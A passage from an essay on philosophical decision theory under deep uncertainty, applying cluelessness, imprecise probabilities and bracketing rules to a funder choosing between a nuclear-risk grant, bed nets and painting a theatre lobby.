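If the lobby were her only alternative, the same study would be worth almost nothing. She would already prefer the grant, because she values it at eight lives and the lobby at 0.01 of a life. The study could change her mind only by showing that *p* is zero, in which case she would paint the lobby instead. That possibility is worth 0.0099 of a life, or about $50.

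An imperfect study can also be worthless when the alternative is the nets. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. If it reports that *p* is 10%, the chance that this is correct is still only about one in twelve, because most such reports would be false alarms. The grant is then worth 67 lives, so she still buys the nets. The study's result could change her decision only if the study were right more than 97% of the time. At 99%, the study is worth about four lives, or $20,000.

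All these calculations start from the 1% figure. An unbounded agnostic doesn't have that figure, so she can't rank the study above the lobby, just as she couldn't rank the grant above it. Spending $30,000 on painting the lobby is worth 0.0003 of a life. A perfect study at the same price is worth more than that only if the chance that *p* is 10% is above about one in two million, and she won't accept even that lower bound. If she commissions an ordinary, imperfect study anyway, belief inertia means that her probability will still run from 0 to 1 after she has spent the $30,000.

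## Are trivial projects any easier to assess?

The argument against the agnostic depends on the assumption that painting the lobby is worth 0.01 of a life and the nets are worth 200 lives. She could object that nobody knows these values. Paint and bed nets both have effects that continue long after anyone stops counting them. If those effects are large enough, her critics may be unable to rank two ordinary charities, let alone compare a charity with work to prevent a catastrophe.

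### A boy in the Danube

Johann Kühberger, who directed the music at Passau cathedral, told his successor that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen retells the story and adds that, if it is true, the same terrible consequences followed from much more ordinary events, such as Kühberger's parents' decision to have a child.

The philosopher James Lenman turned this kind of case into a general argument in 2000. If we judge acts by their consequences, we have to count all the consequences, but we can foresee hardly any of them, so we are clueless about which acts are better. Philosophers now use "cluelessness" to mean being unable to say which of two acts has the better consequences overall, because the indirect effects are unknown and large.

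Hilary Greaves's paper *Cluelessness* (2016) explains why even trivial acts are affected. If you help an old lady across the road, you hold up other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do then depends on your having stopped to help. The painters' van would have the same sort of effect on the traffic outside the theatre.

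These effects reach more people with each generation instead of fading, and the good and bad ones will not cancel out exactly. Greaves points to the mathematics of random walks, in which the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose painting the lobby has a million unforeseen effects, each as likely to save a life as to end one. On average, the total will be about 800 lives away from zero in either direction, which makes 0.01 of a life look irrelevant.

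That is a problem for anyone who wants to know which choice will actually turn out better, but the funder is comparing expected values. For every story in which the van's arrival leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which the van's absence does. Greaves concludes that effects like these add nothing to the difference in expected value, so the lobby is still worth 0.01 of a life.

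Lenman would object that this relies on the principle of indifference. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks it holds when two stories are exact counterparts, and notes that we'd have to ignore most medical trials if we rejected all reasoning of this kind. This seems right, and the agnostic can accept it and remain agnostic. "Nuclear war" and "no nuclear war" are not counterparts, so she still doesn't have to put the risk at 50%. She may also have no idea how probable a future dictator is, but that makes no difference to her choice as long as the probability is the same with or without the van.

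### Effects that don't come in pairs

Some unknown effects don't cancel out even in expectation. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for choices in which we have some reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be better than those of another, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The main example is bed nets.

Nets save children, which might make the population larger. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them, and according to Mogensen, the Gates Foundation thinks that saving children's lives now reduces population size. Some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since it would strain nature more but might also produce more inventions. And if foreign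 donors pay for health care, governments may feel less pressure to provide it. None of these considerations is matched by an equal and opposite one.

The effects needn't be large to matter. Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that estimate, $1 million of nets does more harm than good if it raises the risk of extinction by more than two in a hundred trillion. For the lobby, the threshold is one in a billion billion.

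### A child's life or a child's wish

Mogensen's argument about the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation goes as follows:

1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their possible effects on the distant future.
2. The evidence about those effects is too thin for precise probabilities, so a reasonable donor has a set of them.
3. The set is spread so widely that, on at least one member, Make-A-Wish does more good.
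4. Under maximality, a donor prefers one charity only if it does better on every member.
5. So a donor who wants only to do the most good, impartially considered, need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

The donor need not prefer Make-A-Wish either. As of 2018, the average wish cost about $7,500 and a net about $4.50, and GiveWell put the cost of saving the life of a child under five at $4,471 to $4,491. Counting the nets' other benefits, GiveWell estimated that it cost $757 to $3,197 to do as much good as saving such a child. One wish cost as much as nearly 1,700 nets, or as saving about 1.7 children's lives. Mogensen doesn't dispute these figures, but they make very little difference if the first step is right about how much the distant future counts.

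The third step is the weakest. Mogensen admits he can't prove it, because there is no accepted theory of how widely a set of probabilities should spread given the evidence. He appeals instead to intuition, which he thinks is strong enough to put the burden of proof on people who disagree.

A different decision rule might also preserve the usual ranking when there are more than two charities. Suppose the donor worries that nets are harmful because they increase the population. On the probabilities that support this worry, a family-planning charity should do more good than granting a wish. If every probability in the set favors at least one charity over Make-A-Wish, even if it isn't always the same charity, E-admissibility forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, although maximality may still permit it. But Mogensen isn't sure that such charities exist, since family planning could also have bad side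 effects.

Greaves raises a more general doubt by pointing out that choosing a degree, having children, giving up caffeine and a government's decision to go to war all involve the same kind of conflicting reasons. Most people make the everyday choices without feeling paralysed, and we would worry about someone who couldn't. So either donors who feel paralysed are overreacting, or something other than conflicting reasons is bothering them. Greaves leaves this open, along with the simpler view that rational people just settle on a probability and act on it.

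Mogensen is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are correct. But he can't find a decision theory that supports them, takes the distant future seriously and doesn't play down how little we know.

### The agnostic gets company

If Mogensen is right, even a donor who knows all the malaria statistics can't rank nets above wishes, for much the same reason that the agnostic funder can't rank her grant above the paint. So the funder is no more at fault than the donor. A critic who accuses the funder of having no basis for her priorities, while confidently recommending nets as doing the most good, needs to answer Mogensen's argument first.

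This is a fair reply to the critic, but it doesn't give her the ranking she wanted. Not knowing the rival's value makes her position worse. If the two unknowns are unrelated, maximality puts the grant first only when its lowest possible value is higher than the rival's highest. If painting the lobby might be worth as much as ten lives, she needs a lower bound of 0.125% on the probability of catastrophe instead of 1.25 in a million. If it might be worth more than 8,000 lives, no lower bound is high enough.

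If effects on the distant future make painting the lobby impossible to assess, they make the grant impossible to assess too, because it might put a different generation of officials in charge of the missiles. She would then have trouble showing even that the grant is better than burning the money, since the dominance argument works only if the grant has no harmful side effects.

She could avoid all this by counting only the people alive now, as the example does. Painting the lobby would then have to raise the probability of catastrophe by 1.25 in a trillion to offset the pleasure it gives. This is still a tiny increase, but it is hard to think of a reason why paint would make a war more likely rather than less. Nearly all of its unknown effects, like the van's, cancel out. So painting the lobby is probably easier to assess than the grant or the nets.

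### A grant that makes war more likely

The grant might increase the risk it is meant to reduce, which is a more obvious problem than its distant side effects. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) take several examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens could help somebody build a biological weapon. Even publicity about catastrophic risks could give malicious people ideas.

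In the running example, *r* (the fraction of the risk removed) would then be negative, and at minus one in a million the grant would cost 8,000*p* lives in expectation. Let *h* be the probability that the grant helps, and suppose that otherwise it does equal harm. Its expected value is then

8,000*p*(2*h* − 1) lives.

| Probability of catastrophe | Grant certain to help | 60% likely to help | 50% likely to help | 40% likely to help |
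|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0 | −0.016 |
| 1% | 80 | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| 10% | 800 | 160 | 0 | −160 |

If the risk is 1%, the grant is better than painting the lobby as long as *h* is above 50.00625%, so the funder needs to think the grant only slightly more likely to help than to harm. But if *h* is exactly 50%, the grant is worth nothing, and she should have the lobby painted however probable the catastrophe is.

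She may be unable to give *h* a precise value either. Suppose she knows that the risk is exactly 10%, but can say only that *h* is between 45% and 60%. The grant is then worth anywhere from −80 to 160 lives, and under maximality it is incomparable with the lobby. If the risk were 1%, the range would be −8 to 16 lives, so a more probable catastrophe only increases both the possible harm and the possible benefit.

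This problem is more serious for some grants than for others. Hardly anyone thinks repairing a faulty early-warning radar makes an accidental war more likely, but people have argued for decades about whether smaller arsenals do. Mogensen is sceptical about work on catastrophes in general because there is little good evidence that it achieves its aims and little prospect of getting any.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill are more optimistic. Kollin and colleagues quote their view that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. That would be ten lives for $1 million, which would also pay for a thousand lobbies. Kollin and colleagues think this confidence is unjustified because such work could backfire in many ways, and in many more that nobody has thought of. Their examples show that good intentions don't establish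 the sign of *r*. But the examples concern particular kinds of grant, and a funder can look for a grant to which they don't apply.

Even a grant that succeeds might turn out badly if humanity's future is bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers the view that we know nothing about whether the distant future will contain more good than bad. The paper cites Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, whose accuracy fell close to chance when they forecast about five years ahead. If a good future and an equally bad one are equally likely, the distant future has an expected value of zero. The value of work to prevent extinction is then roughly the number of people who would die multiplied by the reduction in risk.

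This leaves the funder with her original figure of 8 billion lives. But it again depends on the principle of indifference, and good and bad futures are not exact counterparts in the way that the van's arrival and absence are. If she instead uses a range of probabilities and includes future generations, the grant could have enormous positive or negative value, even if it is certain to reduce the risk.

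### Guests at a Christmas party

A more radical objection is that probabilities about the far future are undefined. Masrani raised it in *A case against strong longtermism* (December 2020), which disputes the view that the far-future effects of our actions matter most. Masrani argued that infinitely many futures are possible, since somebody could shout any whole number, and that no assignment of probabilities to them is the right one. Masrani concluded that the expected number of future people is undefined.

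In the discussion that followed, Max Daniel replied that this would also rule out estimating how many guests will come to a Christmas party tomorrow. A housemate could walk in at any moment and shout any whole number, so even the next minute could go in infinitely many ways. It is sensible to ignore the shouting and think only about the number of guests. Daniel argued that we can ignore irrelevant details in the same way when estimating how many people will be alive in a trillion years. Good grounds for a probability may be much harder to find in that case, but this is because we have less evidence.

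Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the estimates of nuclear risk used earlier, asked what Masrani would bet on. Suppose you must bet either that there will be at least 7 billion people next year or that there will be at least 8 billion. If both probabilities are undefined, you could take either bet, but clearly you should choose 7 billion. Another commenter pointed out that you don't need probabilities to see this, because the first bet wins whenever the second does. The agnostic can already use this kind of reasoning, which is called dominance.

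Thornley's other example is harder to answer. You can bet on a six-sided die landing on 1 or on a twenty-sided die landing on 1. Neither result guarantees the other, so dominance doesn't help, but the six-sided die is obviously the better bet. The choice between the grant and the lobby is more like this one.

Masrani answered in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* (2021) that probabilities are tools we use when they help us achieve some goal. We give each side of a die a probability of one sixth because that works, and we might choose different figures if the die fell in sand. Nobody has to have a probability for everything, but anyone who uses one has to defend it with data or a physical theory. Masrani thinks neither is available for the long-term future of society.

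Masrani also argued that if we had to assign a probability to everything, we couldn't make ordinary choices. The Pasadena game is a gamble whose expected value depends on the order in which you add up its payoffs, so it has no definite expected value. If you must give some tiny probability to playing it after you order a pizza, then ordering a pizza has no definite expected value either, and you can't compare it with ordering Chinese food.

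The appeal to infinity does little to help the agnostic. As Thornley noted, someone trying to reduce the risk of extinction this century can start with just two outcomes, that humanity dies out before 2100 or that it doesn't. Masrani's view of probabilities as tools is more promising for the agnostic, because it lets her decline to use one. But then, as before, the grant has no expected value to compare with the lobby's. If she does want to use a probability, she can't choose it by its usefulness, because assuming a risk of 1% is useful for justifying the grant and assuming one in a billion is useful for justifying the paint. She would need evidence such as the false alarms and the arsenals to choose between them.

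Masrani had complained that longtermists compare a known number of lives saved by nets with an undefined quantity. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who defended a cautious version of longtermism in the same discussion, replied that if you include the nets' indirect effects, their value is undefined too.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people would ignore the effects they can't judge and decide based on the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing and turn it into two exact rules. Both use an ordinary comparison over a set of probabilities, in which one option is better for someone than another if it is at least as good on every probability and better on at least one.

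- Bottom-up bracketing makes this comparison separately for each person. It sets aside everyone for whom neither option is better and the two aren't equal, then compares the total benefits to everybody else.
- Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups for which the comparison gives an answer. One option ranks first if it is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

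They apply both kinds of bracketing to a simplified version of Mogensen's choice. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, gives one child a benefit of 10, and a donation to Make-A-Wish gives another child a benefit of 1. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 30% if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor chooses the nets. In total, Make-A-Wish is worth 6 and the nets are worth between −60 and 15, so the donor can't rank them. Under both kinds of bracketing, the donor sets aside the future generations and ranks the nets first, by 10 to 1.

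The rules give strange results for the agnostic funder. Suppose *r* is one in a million and she has a vacuous credence about the catastrophe. The grant then lowers each person's chance of dying by somewhere between zero and one in a million. For people who never go to the theatre, the grant is better than the paint, since it can't hurt them and might help. For people who do go, the comparison depends on how many share the pleasure. If there are 1,000, each gets the equivalent of ten millionths of a life, which is more than the grant could give them. If there are 20,000, each gets half a millionth, which may be more or less than the grant gives them.

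| What she knows about the grant | People who enjoy the paint | Verdict of both kinds of bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| It removes a millionth of any risk | 1,000 | No ranking |
| It removes a millionth of any risk | 20,000 | Grant first |
| It may remove or add a millionth | 1,000 | Lobby first |
| It may remove or add a millionth | 20,000 | No ranking |

In the second row, the agnostic gets the ranking she wanted without any lower bound, because both rules set aside the theatregoers and everyone else is better off with the grant. But the total pleasure is 0.01 of a life in every row, and it is hard to believe that preventing a nuclear war should come first only if that pleasure is spread thinly enough. The same reasoning would also put the wizard's grant application first.

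The third row is closer to what Kollin and colleagues have in mind, since they think bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over attempts to shape the far future. Nobody can say whether a grant that may backfire is good or bad for the people who stay at home, so both rules ignore its effect on them. The theatregoers certainly gain more from the paint than from the grant, so the lobby comes first. The nets would beat such a grant in the same way. If they protect 400,000 people, each person gains a one-in-2,000 chance of being saved, a far larger benefit than the grant could give them.

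The results also depend on what counts as a beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues suggest that it may be better to use short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time, than whole people. If the funder uses episodes, the paint is better than the grant for the minutes people spend in the lobby, however many people share it, because the grant adds at most a millionth to the chance of being alive for those minutes. The grant then no longer comes first in the second row. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) presents the bottom-up rule as a person-centred response to cluelessness, which would suggest using whole people. But whether to prevent a nuclear war shouldn't depend on whether the funder uses people or episodes.

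Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule because the bottom-up rule can lead you to choose an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose one project gives Ann a benefit of 1, and gives 10 to Ben if it rains or to Cat if it doesn't. A second project gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to Cat if it rains or to Ben if it doesn't. The second project's total is 20 and the first's is 11, whether or not it rains. But if you have no idea whether it will rain, you can't say which project is better for Ben or for Cat. Under the bottom-up rule, you therefore set Ben and Cat aside and choose the first project because it is better for Ann.

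Both rules can also rank options in a circle. Suppose again that you have no idea whether it will rain.

| Project | Ann's benefit | Ben's benefit if it rains | Ben's benefit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

You can't say whether A or B is better for Ben, so you choose A over B for Ann's sake. For the same reason, you choose B over C. But C has a higher total than A in any weather, so you choose C over A. Someone with these preferences could be led through a series of swaps to something worse than what they started with. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first ruling out any plan that the ordinary comparison would reject at some step, then bracketing only among the remaining plans.

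They acknowledge that this version may not always recommend gathering information when it seems obvious that one should. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, similarly worries that bracketing can set aside the value of information along with the direct effects. A funder who can't tell whether a study of nuclear risk would lead to better or worse decisions might therefore leave the study's benefits out of the comparison, even if it is her best chance to find out whether the grant would help.
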